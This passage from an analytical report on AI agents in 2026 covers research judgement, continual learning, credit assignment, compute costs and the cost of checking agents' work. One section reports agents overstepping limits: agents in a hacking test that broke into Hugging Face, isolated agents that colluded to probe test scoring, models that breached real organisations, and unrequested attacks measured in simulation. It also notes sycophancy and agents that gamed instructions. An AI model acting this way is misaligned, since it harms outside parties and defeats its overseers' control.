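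The agents' first ideas were good and resembled the authors' own early approaches. But the agents abandoned the ambitious ones after quick tests on small, artificial or hand-picked data. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other tried a few ways of detecting changed data and, when they all failed, concluded that no such method could work. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed its work, called that conclusion "a huge leap".

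More time would probably not have helped, since both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. AI reviewers told them about many of the faults that the human experts later found, and about 15 rounds of the agents' own review never produced a recommendation to accept. The agents added caveats and narrowed their claims instead of starting again, as they needed to.

Kirgis and colleagues point out that the evidence doesn't show a good AI reviewer could check this kind of research the way Lean checks mathematical proofs. Both papers deserved rejection, so a reviewer that rejects everything would have scored just as well.

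Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. Some of the study's core team are also known for doubting that AI research will soon start accelerating itself, a bias they disclose. A further run with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own harness failed in much the same way, so a fault in the first harness probably doesn't explain the failures. Stronger models have appeared since, and the study couldn't include Claude Fable 5 because Anthropic had limited its abilities in AI research. The results are good evidence about agents in mid-2026 but weaker evidence about agents at the end of the year.

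A similar case comes from the AI Village, a project in which groups of agents pursue open-ended goals. In one experiment, the agents had to train an existing language model further, and Kirgis and colleagues say that poor choice of data was again a main reason for failure. This evidence isn't fully independent, because Shoshannah Tekofsky, who reported the experiment, is one of Kirgis's co-authors.

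People supplied the question in both the proofs and these studies. The mathematical problems also came with an exact definition of success, whereas in the AI papers the agents had to decide what evidence would answer the question. It is an open research problem whether better models will acquire that kind of judgement by themselves.

### Agents that went beyond their instructions

The agents in the Bun port that emptied out functions violated the spirit of an instruction, which wasted a few hours. Other agents went much further in 2026. In July, during a test of hacking ability, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's investigation, published in August, found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had been exchanging messages, and that about 700 joined the attack. They seem to have been trying mainly to find out how the test was scored.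 At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests, according to Anadolu Agency.

These incidents are evidence of high ability, because breaking into a real company takes many steps that build on one another, against defences that weren't designed to be a fair test. A weaker agent would have failed without causing harm.

The UK's AI Security Institute has measured how often something similar happens in simulation. With OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off, an early version of GPT-6 Astra completed an unrequested attack on targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of runs, according to The Next Web. The older GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%. Yet *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next* relays OpenAI's finding that Astra behaves more responsibly than its predecessors in browsing and office settings. These findings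 can both be true because the settings differ, and because the institute counted completed attacks, so part of the rise may reflect greater skill rather than a greater tendency to overstep.

OpenAI had planned to release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, to the public in October. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in September that OpenAI had shelved the release because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI did so even though a more capable product would have been valuable to sell at the time.

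An employer has the same problem on a smaller scale. Suppose an agent handles 1,000 jobs a day and seriously exceeds its authority in one job out of 10,000, or once every ten days on average. A manager who inspects 5% of the jobs will miss 19 out of 20 such cases and discover the other one after the damage is done. A success rate of 99.99% is therefore not enough to justify giving this agent free use of the company's accounts.

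Security tests exaggerate the risk in some respects, because the agents in them have already been told to attack something, unlike a bookkeeping agent. The rate of serious overstepping in office work is probably far lower than 29.2%, but it is unknown, which makes it hard for a firm to insure against or plan for. As a precaution, a firm can restrict what an agent can reach, monitor every run, or require approval for consequential steps. OpenAI now monitors its agents broadly, which it says takes substantial computing power.

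GPT-6.2 Astra's greater readiness to ask for permission makes it safer to employ, but each request needs a person to answer it.

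## Abilities that may need new research

Like new employees, AI agents often ask for permission. Employees ask less after a few months, because they have learned which decisions the firm leaves to them. Agents don't yet learn on the job in this way, and researchers disagree about whether more training of the current kind will change that or a new method is needed. They disagree in the same way about how agents could learn to judge what is worth doing.

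### The obstacles that AISI identified

In autumn 2025, *Understanding AI Trajectories*, a report from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) by Heitmann, Hinrichsen and colleagues, examined the obstacles by comparing the systems of the time with hypothetical ones that could automate most cognitive labour. It drew on a literature review, interviews with experts inside and outside the institute, and a workshop with AISI's research staff. Because the report was about obstacles to a fairly early arrival of such systems, most of the experts interviewed were people who expect continued scaling of language models to be enough to produce them. The institute's summary, *Mapping the limitations of current AI systems* (2025), warns that the report therefore doesn't represent the full range of expert opinion.

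Some people who expect scaling to succeed thought that full automation would be impossible without continual learning, and most agreed that AI's failure to produce original scientific insights was a major shortcoming. These obstacles are more convincing when acknowledged by people who expect scaling to succeed than when named by a lifelong critic, though the same people may overlook an obstacle that would prove them wrong.

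The report identifies eight limitations, and AISI's summary discusses the six areas below.

| Area | Sign of progress AISI suggested | Evidence since then |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks that are hard to verify | Wins in contests that only human judges can mark, such as essay prizes | METR's own staff, not a contest jury, rated newer models "borderline above the bar" on judgement tasks |
| Tasks that take people a long time | Longer METR horizons, in software and beyond it | A reported horizon of about a working week, in software |
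| Complex environments | Better results in field tests such as Project Vend | Claude's shop became profitable, but customers could still trick it |
| Reliability | Better scores on long chains of reasoning, and fewer false statements | Slight improvement in the Princeton study |
| Adaptability | Models that adjust their own weights, in use outside the laboratory | Research prototypes |
| Original insight | More AI hypotheses confirmed, and AI papers in leading journals | Computer-checked proofs in mathematics, but clear rejections for two papers on AI |

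Progress on long tasks has been faster than AISI's extrapolation, in which horizons doubled every seven months and reached a month by 2030. At that rate, the horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes that METR first measured for GPT-5 in August 2025 would reach forty hours in January 2028. The press reported a forty-hour horizon for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released 16 months before that, in September 2026. Starting from METR's later, higher estimate for GPT-5 reduces the lead to about a year.

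The experts' view of original insight has held up least well. AISI reported that agents built to write scientific papers mostly recycled existing ideas or pursued uninteresting hypotheses. About a year later, agents were producing original mathematical proofs that a computer could check. Yet AISI's description still fits the two rejected AI papers fairly well.

Some limitations on the list don't reflect a lack of ability. For example, AISI points out that models may state falsehoods confidently because their training rewards confident claims. Developers could reduce that fault by changing how they score answers, without a new kind of model. Limitations are harder to fix when nobody knows how to produce a good score, or how to use it once a project has finished.

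### Training without an answer key

Reinforcement learning only works if some attempts score higher than others. In one common version, the model attempts the same task several times, and the training program compares each attempt's score, rᵢ, with the average score of the group, r̄:

Aᵢ = rᵢ − r̄

The program then adjusts the model to make attempts with a positive A more likely and attempts with a negative A less likely. If two of eight attempts pass a test, the average is 0.25, so each pass has an A of +0.75 and each failure has an A of −0.25. If all eight fail, every A is zero and the model learns nothing from them, even if one attempt was nearly right.

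Partial marks can show progress that pass-or-fail marking hides. *Three years of progress in 500 lines of code* gave 12 models the same assignment: reproduce an experiment from a 2018 paper on AI safety. In the experiment, two players argue about which digit an image shows by revealing a few pixels at a time to a judge. Each model made three attempts, which were marked against 14 requirements for a correct version. The number of requirements met had been rising since GPT-3.5, but almost every attempt before GPT-5 failed as a whole, so pass-or-fail marking makes the ability seem to appear all at once.

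According to the essay, a task may look impossible to verify only because current attempts are too poor to tell apart. In 2023, a list of requirements would have been nearly useless for training because the attempts met so few of them. The same list became useful once models produced partial solutions. This is a good reason to distrust the impression that agents are making no progress at research, but the evidence comes from one task with one marker. In addition, the researcher could write the list only because the experiment already existed. Nobody knows the requirements for an open research question in advance.

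Much professional work lies between these cases. The accountants who wrote the bookkeeping task described earlier could specify 24 marking criteria because they knew what a correct reconciliation contains. Such lists, called *rubrics*, can turn much expert work into a nearly checkable task. They work less well for a report whose main merit might be a point the rubric's writer hadn't thought of.

Another option is to have a second model mark the attempts. Whether this works depends on the kind of mistakes the marker makes. Suppose it reverses one verdict in five at random. Good attempts then pass 80% of the time and bad ones 20%, so the gap between their pass rates shrinks from 100 percentage points to 60. Training is slower, but it still improves the model.

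A consistent marking mistake is more harmful than a random one. If the marker always prefers longer reports, the model learns to write them. The problem grows as the model improves, because the remaining differences in quality become small compared with the bonus for length. A research agent trained this way might learn to satisfy an AI reviewer by adding caveats, much as the agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study narrowed their claims when they should have started again.

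Human marking has the same weakness. Developers have long used people's ratings to train chatbots to behave well, and people tend to like being agreed with. The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes "mostly in English"* quotes Karpathy, a former researcher at OpenAI and Tesla, who found early in 2026 that coding agents were "still a little too sycophantic" and didn't push back when they should. Training on people's ratings probably explains part of his complaint.

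Agents have nevertheless improved at work that no program can mark, including GDPval's office tasks and METR's judgement tasks. These improvements don't show which kind of training was responsible, but they are evidence against the strong claim that agents improve only at work that can be marked automatically.

### Notes, long context and changed weights

An agent loses what is in its context window when a session ends, though saved notes remain for later sessions. Changing its behaviour without a reminder requires changing the model's *weights*, the numbers that determine how it responds to a prompt.

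*Empowering Real-World* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) surveys systems that use notes for much more than storing facts. Voyager, an agent that plays the video game Minecraft, saves each piece of code that worked and reuses it later. With Reflexion, an agent writes down what went wrong in a failed attempt and reads this before the next one. The bookkeeping agent from the first section might have avoided its $23,500 mistake if it had noted in an earlier session that the firm charges contract lawyers' fees to its clients.

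But an agent has to find the right note and recognise that it applies. A rule such as "Ask before paying more than $500" is easy to write down and follow, but it is much harder to write down how an experienced bookkeeper senses that an invoice looks wrong. Tang and colleagues observe that an agent that only looks information up has not learned it, and has just become better at making queries.

Notes also go out of date, and the agent then has to abandon a conclusion it had relied on. *A Taxonomy of Cognitive Capability Gaps in Generative and Agentic AI* (Akinrele, Penchala and colleagues, August 2026) cites a test called Belief-R, in which many models struggled to change a conclusion when new information required it. Models that adapted better were often worse at keeping conclusions that were still sound. The survey also finds that better memory systems have substantially improved what agents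 retain, but that this memory remains largely outside the model.

#### Why new training overwrites old skills

Changing the weights, which seems the obvious remedy, can destroy what the model already knew, a problem researchers call *catastrophic forgetting*. According to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, researchers first observed it in tiny models more than 35 years ago, and it still affects large ones.

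A model with only two weights can show how learning a new task makes a model worse at an old one. Suppose the model answers w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are its inputs, and both weights are 1. In the old task, the inputs are 1 and 1 and the correct answer is 2, which the model gives. In the new task, the inputs are 1 and 0 and the correct answer is 3. Training on the new task raises w₁ to 3 but leaves w₂ at 1, because w₂ is multiplied by 0 and doesn't affect the answer. The model now gets the new task right but answers 4 on the old one. Weights of 3 and −1 would have solved both tasks, but training would have lowered w₂ only if it had included examples of the old task.

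IBM's *AI inches toward a more human kind of memory* describes the usual remedies, which also work differently in this small model. *Replay* mixes old examples into the new training, so that it can find the weights 3 and −1. It requires access to the old examples, though, and for a large language model these include much of the internet. *Regularisation* penalises changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks:

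total loss = loss on the new task + λ Σ Fᵢ(wᵢ − wᵢ*)²

Here wᵢ* is a weight's old value, Fᵢ measures how much the old task depended on it, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. If the loss is the squared error and λ and both F values are 1, training stops at w₁ = 2. The model then outputs 3 on the old task and 2 on the new one, so it is wrong by one on both. Large models usually have many weights that an old task hardly used, which makes the compromise less severe. Finally, developers can add new weights for each new skill. This avoids the conflict, but the model keeps growing and needs a way to select which weights to use for each request.

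#### Results from 2025 and 2026

Google's Nested Learning, from late 2025, lets parts of a model learn at different speeds. Fast parts handle the immediate context, slower ones capture lasting patterns, and the deepest layers remain mostly fixed. Transformer compares this to the human brain, where the hippocampus stores new memories quickly and the neocortex changes slowly. Google's prototype, Hope, did better than a standard language model on tests of language and common sense. It also beat some alternative designs, such as Mamba 2, at finding details in long texts. None of these tests measures whether an agent improves at a job over several months, and Gabe Goodhart of IBM says the results don't solve forgetting.

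A method from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology uses one model as both teacher and student. According to Geeky Gadgets' *Why AI Models Forget & How MIT Fixed It With Knowledge Retention*, the student learns by producing its own answers and aligning them with the teacher's reasoning, instead of copying finished answers. The model forgets less than with conventional training, but the method needs more computation. In September 2026, Leiphone's *强化学习大本营新作* reported that a team at the University of Alberta had proposed FAME, a mathematical framework for reinforcement learning that continues from task to task.

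These methods are still some way from producing an agent that learns a firm's habits by working there. Such an agent would have to choose which of its experiences to learn from, and office work rarely comes with a score to guide that choice. Even an agent that forgot nothing could learn the wrong lesson from a customer who was in a bad mood.

Researchers also disagreed about how long a solution would take. Transformer reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel called the lack of continual learning a "huge huge problem" in June 2025 and didn't expect a solution within the next few years. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, agreed with him. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thought the problem was easier than it seemed, and his colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. As of August, Akinrele and colleagues' survey supported Patel. But if better notes are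 good enough for most jobs, Amodei could be right in practice even if nobody solves the problem in Patel's sense.

*A Definition of AGI* gives ten cognitive abilities equal weight and scores GPT-4 at 27% and GPT-5 at 57%, with long-term memory storage as a critical deficit. An average can easily hide this weakness, because a system with no long-term memory could score 90% and still be unable to remember the previous day's work.

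An agent that learned by changing its weights would also be harder to depend on. Goodhart points out that businesses trust a model partly because its weights don't change, so what worked yesterday should work today. Spot checks rely on the same assumption. An accountant who has checked 60 month-end closes knows less about the next one if the agent has been changing, perhaps differently for each client. Notes have an advantage here because a person can read a bad note and delete it.

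### Tracing a late result to its causes

Suppose an agent works on a product launch for six months and the product sells badly. Most of the thousands of actions it took were probably fine, and to learn from the failure it has to work out which ones weren't. Researchers call this *credit assignment*. AISI mentions it as one reason strategic decisions are hard to train on, since their consequences appear late and are difficult to attribute.

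The simplest form of reinforcement learning gives every action in an attempt the same credit. The model still learns, because over many attempts good actions appear in successes more often than bad ones do, but longer projects require more attempts. To estimate roughly how many, suppose a project contains n independent choices between two options, and each choice raises or lowers the final result by the same amount. It then takes about 4n completed projects for the measured effect of one choice to be twice its standard error, which means 40 projects for ten choices and 40,000 for 10,000 choices.

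This overstates the difficulty somewhat, because similar choices recur across projects and training can work without certainty about each one. But no company can launch 40,000 products to find out what works, and each attempt at a long project takes longer and costs more than an attempt at a short one.

One remedy is to estimate along the way how well the project is going. If V is the estimated chance of success, the credit for an action is the change in V that follows it:

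credit = V(after) − V(before)

If choosing a better supplier raises the estimate from 40% to 55%, that choice is credited with 15 percentage points before the sales figures arrive. The idea is old, and Richard Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning, developed it into a general method in the 1980s. It works very well in games, where a program can play millions of times and check its estimates against the results.

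Estimating V halfway through a research project itself requires judgement. The agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study gave up their most ambitious ideas after quick tests on poor data, so their estimates were bad at the very points where the human researchers behind the papers had persisted. If such an agent received credit based on its own estimates, it would learn to give up even earlier.

Long software projects largely avoid the problem of late results. In the Bun port, the compiler and the tests checked each piece of code soon after an agent wrote it, so nobody had to trace a failure back through 11 days of work. The rapid growth of METR's time horizons is only weak evidence that agents can learn from late results, because even a program that would take a person a week to write produces error messages throughout the work.

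People can't run 40,000 projects either. A manager learns from a handful of launches by thinking about why each one went as it did and by reading about other people's. Agents can try to do the same, as they do in Reflexion by writing reflections on their attempts, and this takes far fewer attempts than trial and error. What they learn then depends on how well they explain the result. Karpathy complained that coding agents make wrong assumptions and build on them without checking, and an agent that misdiagnoses a failure could carry its mistake into every later project.

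### Whether present methods are enough

Todd (2026) gives the main argument for continuing as before in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. In March 2025 he predicted that four sources of progress would keep working through 2028: training on text, reinforcement learning, more computation at the time of use, and better harnesses. By October 2026 all four were still working, and his forecasts for the end of 2026 had already proved too low. AI Frontiers' *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* names visual processing and continual learning as the biggest remaining challenges, but expects ordinary research and engineering to deal with most of what is missing.

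This record deserves a lot of weight, because people who bet against the present methods over those 18 months were mostly wrong. However, it is stronger evidence about abilities that were already improving than about learning on the job, where there was little improvement to extrapolate. It is also unclear what counts as a present method. If models whose weights keep changing after release become common in 2028, supporters of scaling could call this engineering, while critics could call it the missing breakthrough. Heitmann and colleagues find that more computation drove much of the progress so far, but are uncertain how much of the remaining progress will need fundamental research.

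Critics have doubted for years that language models can acquire these abilities at all. The *International AI Safety Report* (January 2025) noted that some scientists thought AI still lacked people's deep conceptual understanding and abstract reasoning. The claim about abstract reasoning is hard to maintain after the proofs of autumn 2026. *Bridging the Gap* (2025) lists seven deficits, including ones in self-evaluation and adaptive learning, and attributes them to how present systems are built.

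*What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) likewise separates limits that the present approach can address from structural gaps that it can't close. The distinction is useful, but critics tend to apply it to the model alone. A language model can't remember last week's work because of how it is built, but an agent with good notes can remember some of it. The relevant test is therefore whether a limit remains once the model has tools and a harness. The inability to solve large Towers of Hanoi puzzles, for example, disappeared under those conditions.

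#### World models

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's AI, thinks an intelligent agent needs a *world model*, which predicts how its surroundings will change and what its own actions will cause. His proposed design learns to predict the features that matter for a decision instead of every pixel or word. Predicting that a glass pushed off a table will break, for example, doesn't require predicting where each splinter will land. LeCun is still working on this. NYU CDS's *Ying Wang introduces world model that keeps learning after training* (2026), a November newsletter, describes a system LeCun helped develop that adapts while it plans, such as when an object weighs less than the robot predicted.

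Later results count against the strongest version of LeCun's view, that systems based on language models can't work out how an unfamiliar environment behaves. GPT-6.2 Astra worked out how every game in ARC-AGI-3 behaves, with some help from its harness. Those games are small and rule-bound, however. LeCun's examples come mostly from the physical world, where an agent that succeeds at all office work could still be unable to clear a table. The features in the first section leave out physical tasks.

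Sifakis (2026), in *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems*, considers scaling a "technically unfounded gamble" but doesn't think a world model would be enough either, because it can predict what might happen but can't decide between competing goals. He would combine neural networks with explicit symbolic reasoning. His point about goals is strong, since METR's staff found the models' designs for new evaluations useless, and better predictions alone wouldn't have shown the models what METR needed. His account of current agents is less convincing because he describes them as able to reserve a restaurant table or summarise a document, which leaves out the translation of half a million lines of code. He also wants safety-critical systems to fail about once in 100 million hours of operation, or roughly 11,000 years. That is reasonable for a power grid, but most office work can tolerate far more frequent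 failures.

#### Learning from experience

Sutton objects that language models learn to imitate what people have written, whereas an intelligent system should learn from the consequences of its own actions. This described the models of 2022 better than it describes present ones. Through reinforcement learning, models now act in practice environments and learn from the results. But that learning happens before release, on tasks that a developer has chosen and can score. After release, a model's weights stay the same however much it acts. Sutton's objection has therefore narrowed to continual learning and learning from results that arrive late, where it is hardest to dismiss because agents have made the least progress.

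#### Karpathy's decade

In October 2025, Karpathy said agents "just don't work" and expected the missing pieces, including continual learning, to take about a decade. But he went from writing 80% of his code by hand in November to having agents write 80% of it in December. According to The Decoder's *Andrej Karpathy says programming is "unrecognizable" now that AI agents actually work*, one agent took 30 minutes to build a video analysis dashboard that would have been a weekend project three months earlier.

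His complaint that agents don't work was out of date almost as soon as he made it, but that doesn't settle whether his estimate of a decade is right. He had changed his mind only about whether agents are useful to a programmer who directs them. He still thought they needed a person's direction, judgement, taste and oversight, which is much of what an employee would have to supply without being asked. Learning on the job might take a decade to solve, but none of the faults he listed in January, such as not asking for clarification, obviously needs that long, and GPT-6.2 Astra already asks for clarification more often.

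By October 2026 he was describing a much larger change. Business Today's *Only 5,000 people have access to AI agents* reports his view that the most advanced systems can finish in weeks work that might have taken some of the industry's most experienced professionals years, while most professionals still see only a modest benefit. His main worry had shifted from whether agents can do the work to whether people can keep up with checking it. He warned that when thousands of agents work on one project, their output becomes hard for anyone to review, and that mathematicians may be studying OpenAI's manuscripts for a long time.

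## Compute, price and the cost of checking

Karpathy's worry about checking is partly about money. Somebody has to pay for the hours a specialist spends reviewing an agent's work, and cheaper chips don't reduce that bill. Agents also need compute. Developers need it to train better agents, customers need it to keep an agent running for hours or days, and the industry needs enough to run agents for everyone who wants them at the same time. More compute may not solve the research problems in the last section, but a shortage would hold back even agents that don't depend on solving them.

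### Compute for training

The computation used to train the leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020 (90% interval, four- to sixfold), according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard updated on 5 November 2026. Training costs have risen more slowly, 3.5-fold a year, partly because AI chips have delivered 49% more performance per dollar each year since 2023.

Developers achieved this growth by using more chips at once, using better chips and training for longer. Longer training will probably stop contributing soon. Training runs have become about 1.4 times longer each year, and Epoch AI expects them to reach nine months around 2027, after which a longer run makes little economic sense. If nothing else made up for this, growth in training compute would slow from fivefold to about 3.6-fold a year. Developers could compensate by adding chips faster or by spreading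 one run over several data centres.

Outsiders know much less about the closed models of 2026. The largest training run Epoch AI knows of is still the one for xAI's Grok 4, from July 2025, which used about 5 × 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. If the largest runs kept growing fivefold a year, the largest would have been about 6.5 times that size 14 months later, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. But developers often keep such figures confidential, along with how they divide computation between kinds of training and how much they gain from adding more. METR, which did see Anthropic's internal figures, ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of that company's acceleration.

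### What reinforcement learning costs

Most of a model's training used to be *pre-training*, in which it predicts the next token of existing text and is corrected at every token. In reinforcement learning, an agent may work for hours and write hundreds of thousands of tokens to receive a single score. A pass-or-fail score carries the most information, one bit, when passing and failing are equally likely. If the agent passes 1% of the time, the average is 0.08 bits per attempt, because failure is nearly certain. When a training program compares attempts in groups of eight, 92% of this agent's groups contain only failures, and it learns nothing from them. Long, hard tasks, which developers most want agents to master, are therefore the most expensive to train on, although partial marks help where someone can define them.

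Ord argued in *How Well Does RL Scale?* (October 2025) that reinforcement learning yields poor returns on compute. He began with a chart that OpenAI published with o1, its first *reasoning model*, which works through a problem in writing before it answers. On AIME, an American mathematics contest, 100 times as much inference compute raised o1's score from about 20% to 80%. The same increase in reinforcement learning compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%. Each tenfold increase in training compute thus added roughly half as many percentage points as a tenfold increase in inference compute. At that rate, raising the score from 20% to 80% through reinforcement learning would take 10,000 times as much compute. The training curve for the next model, o3, is roughly consistent with this estimate, rising from 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase.

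Ord explains the rapid gains of 2024 and 2025 by the small amount of reinforcement learning that developers started with. Multiplying a small part of the budget by ten hardly changes the total, but the same step becomes very expensive once that part is large:

| Reinforcement learning compute, as a multiple of pre-training compute | Effect of a tenfold increase on total training compute |
|---|---|
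| 0.01 | × 1.09 |
| 0.1 | × 1.8 |
| 1 | × 5.5 |
| 10 | × 9.2 |

A chart from xAI suggested that Grok 4 had already reached the third row. Ord thought OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were probably not far behind and might manage one more cheap tenfold increase. He estimated that an improvement as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would take a million times as much reinforcement learning. Starting from Grok 4, this would mean replacing every chip in xAI's data centre with five data centres of the same size, and using five years of the world's electricity. Further gains would then have to come mainly from inference compute, which customers pay for every time they use the agent.

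Epoch AI, in *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), agrees that reinforcement learning helps largely by letting models make good use of longer reasoning. But it doubts the 10,000-fold figure, because OpenAI had removed the numbers from the chart's compute scale and the slopes depend on a few points. The slope also depends on the training method. In one comparison, at a much smaller scale than o1, a newer method had more than twice the slope of an older one. By Ord's arithmetic, doubling the slope would cut the required increase from 10,000-fold to 100-fold, the same as for inference. Reinforcement learning also lets agents do tasks they could not have done before with any amount of inference compute, and a comparison on one mathematics contest misses that benefit.

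Progress since then counts against the more pessimistic reading of Ord's argument. METR's time horizons were still doubling about every 3.6 months in November 2026, when cheap increases in reinforcement learning should have been running out. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, found little sign that developers were hiding poor returns by letting agents spend far more on each task. It counted a task as done only if the agent cost less than a set fraction of what a person would cost, and tried fractions from a quarter down to a thirty-second. Under these caps, horizons still doubled about every three months. The remaining possible explanations are better training methods, more pre-training and larger budgets, but the published data aren't enough to separate them.

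### Why token prices and task prices diverge

Developers usually charge customers by the token, but customers want finished tasks. The cost of an attempt is the number of tokens it uses multiplied by the price per token, and token use and price often move in opposite directions.

Agents use many tokens because the harness resends the growing prompt at every turn. If each turn adds 2,000 tokens, a 10-turn run sends 110,000 tokens and a 100-turn run sends about 10 million. Providers give a large discount on *cached input*, text that their computers have already processed. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) breaks down the cost of a set of coding tasks at the list prices of the model Kimi K3. Cached input made up 90% to 94% of the tokens but 27% to 38% of the cost, while the model's output made up about 3% of the tokens and at least half of the cost. Cutting the price of output would therefore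 save more on these tasks than cutting the price of cached input by the same percentage.

A task can become cheaper even as tokens become more expensive. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score about 27% on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. Epoch AI calculates that the cost of reaching that score fell only about threefold, so each token cost nearly three times as much. A task can also be expensive when tokens are cheap, if the model reasons at great length. OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to run o3 at its highest setting on the first version of ARC-AGI.

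Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, allowed for this by multiplying past token prices by the number of tokens each model used on a benchmark. They compared models on science questions, contest mathematics and software repairs. From April 2024 to November 2025, the price of reaching a given score fell by a factor of five to ten a year, so an ability that is new this year will probably be cheap in two years. But the price of running the best model of the day rose by a factor of three to 18 a year, because those models were larger and reasoned for longer.

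*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) finds a much slower decline, based on 21,024 list prices and an estimate of each model's capability. From January 2025 to July 2026, the price per token at constant capability fell by about 40% a year, or a factor of 1.7, with a 95% interval from 10% to 59%. The two studies cover different periods, and Gundlach and colleagues follow the cheapest models that reach a given score, while Zhu's index covers models throughout the market. Zhu's result also depends on how he measures capability. His central estimates run from 29% to 59% a year with other corrections for measurement error and without six benchmarks whose questions may have leaked into training data.

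In Zhu's data, the prices of existing models fell by only about 7% a year. Nearly all of the savings came from new models that offered more capability at a similar price. A firm therefore has to switch models to get most of the savings, and after switching it has to check again which jobs it can trust the agent with.

Customers most need to know whether a finished task has become cheaper, but Zhu's data can't show this. In November he withdrew the per-task result of his August version because the evidence establishes neither a fall nor a rise. The result relied on token counts from a single measurement in the summer of 2026, which he had to apply to all earlier months. Zhu also cites an estimate by Luke Emberson and David Roodman of Epoch AI that the cost of a given level of performance has fallen thirteenfold a year since 2023. They use the cheapest combination of model and reasoning setting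 for each level, and Zhu's per-task data include only 14 of the 87 models on their list of cheapest combinations. There is good evidence that costs have fallen steeply for a customer who always switches to the cheapest agent that can do a fixed task. It doesn't show that the average customer pays less per finished task, since many spend the savings on a better agent.

### Capacity to run agents for everyone

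OpenAI's computing capacity drew about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 and 1.9 gigawatts two years later, enough for roughly 1.5 million American homes. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew even faster over those two years, about 17-fold, because the chips also improved. In 2025 the company split this computing power roughly evenly between research and serving about a billion users. Running more agents for customers can therefore mean fewer experiments, unless total computing power grows.

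Spending plans suggest that the leading developers' computing power will keep growing. OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute for 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Publications*. The leading developers can also outgrow the rest of the industry for a while by renting a larger share of the world's chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and that the five best-equipped developers together probably used less than half. As their share rises, their growth will depend increasingly on total chip production.

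The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is still growing 2.5-fold a year. Broadcom's shipments of TPUs, the AI chips it makes with Google, doubled in computing power between the second and third quarters of 2026. They reached the equivalent of 2 million Nvidia H100s, the usual unit of comparison. The largest known data centre, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the equivalent of 1.5 million H100s.

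Memory may limit agents more than computing speed does. While an agent works, the chips need very fast memory to hold the model and a processed version of everything in the agent's context window. This memory accounted for 63% of the cost of AI chip components by May 2026, up from 52% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. The memory that manufacturers ship through 2027 could be enough to run between 33 million and 171 million agents at once on the leading models, or billions on efficient open ones. The 171 million figure is larger than the number of workers in the United States. Newer chips have helped. Epoch AI finds that capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing power grew 2.6-fold.

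Power and construction respond more slowly. A data centre of about a gigawatt takes roughly two years to build and costs $38 billion up front, so much of the capacity for late 2028 depends on decisions companies are making now. In June, Epoch AI projected that the capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026. They would then need savings or outside finance to keep building at that pace. But an August study of Anthropic concluded that finance was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle.

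Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in June that demand for tokens appeared to be far outpacing supply. A shortage should stop prices from falling, and Zhu found that his index did stop falling between January and July 2026. But his range for those months runs from a 17% fall to a 32% rise, so the pause is weak evidence of a shortage.

#### How much better algorithms could help

Better methods let developers get the same result from less computation, which has the same effect as having more chips. Gundlach and colleagues estimated this *algorithmic efficiency* from the prices of open models. Any company can host these models, so competition keeps profit margins low. After removing the effect of cheaper hardware, they found that algorithmic efficiency improved about threefold a year.

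*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) combines four such estimates. The one from open models is 3.22-fold a year, with a 90% interval of 1.54 to 6.75. At that rate, a fixed number of chips could do twice as much work every seven months, though the interval allows anything from four to 19 months. Another estimate, from image recognition, is that the compute needed halves every nine months, with an error range of four to 25 months.

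The lowest estimate matters most in a shortage. It covers a 6,930-fold gain from 2012 to 2023, of which a factor of 2,700 came from methods whose advantage depends on using more computation. Only the remaining factor of about 2.6, or 9% a year, was independent of scale. At that rate, capacity on a fixed number of chips would take nearly eight years to double. Better algorithms can easily offset a shortage if the high estimates hold without more chips, but much of the historical gain might not have happened without more chips. The high estimates are probably the better guide to running today's agents more cheaply, since they come from the prices of running models, while the low one is a reason for caution about training new ones.

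### The cost of checking

For many jobs, the cost of computation matters less than the cost of finding out whether the agent succeeded. Suppose an attempt costs a dollars, a human check costs c dollars, and the agent succeeds with probability p. If the firm keeps trying until a result passes the check, the average cost is

cost per accepted result = (a + c) / p

If an attempt costs $10, checking it costs $30 and half of attempts succeed, each accepted result costs $80. Cutting the price of an attempt to $1 lowers this to $62. Raising the success rate to 80% at the original prices lowers it to $50, as does halving the cost of a check. Even if computation were free, each accepted result would cost $60, because it would still require two checks on average.

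| Change | Cost per accepted result |
|---|---|
| None | $80 |
| Attempt costs $1 instead of $10 | $62 |
| Success rate rises to 80% | $50 |
| Check costs $15 instead of $30 | $50 |

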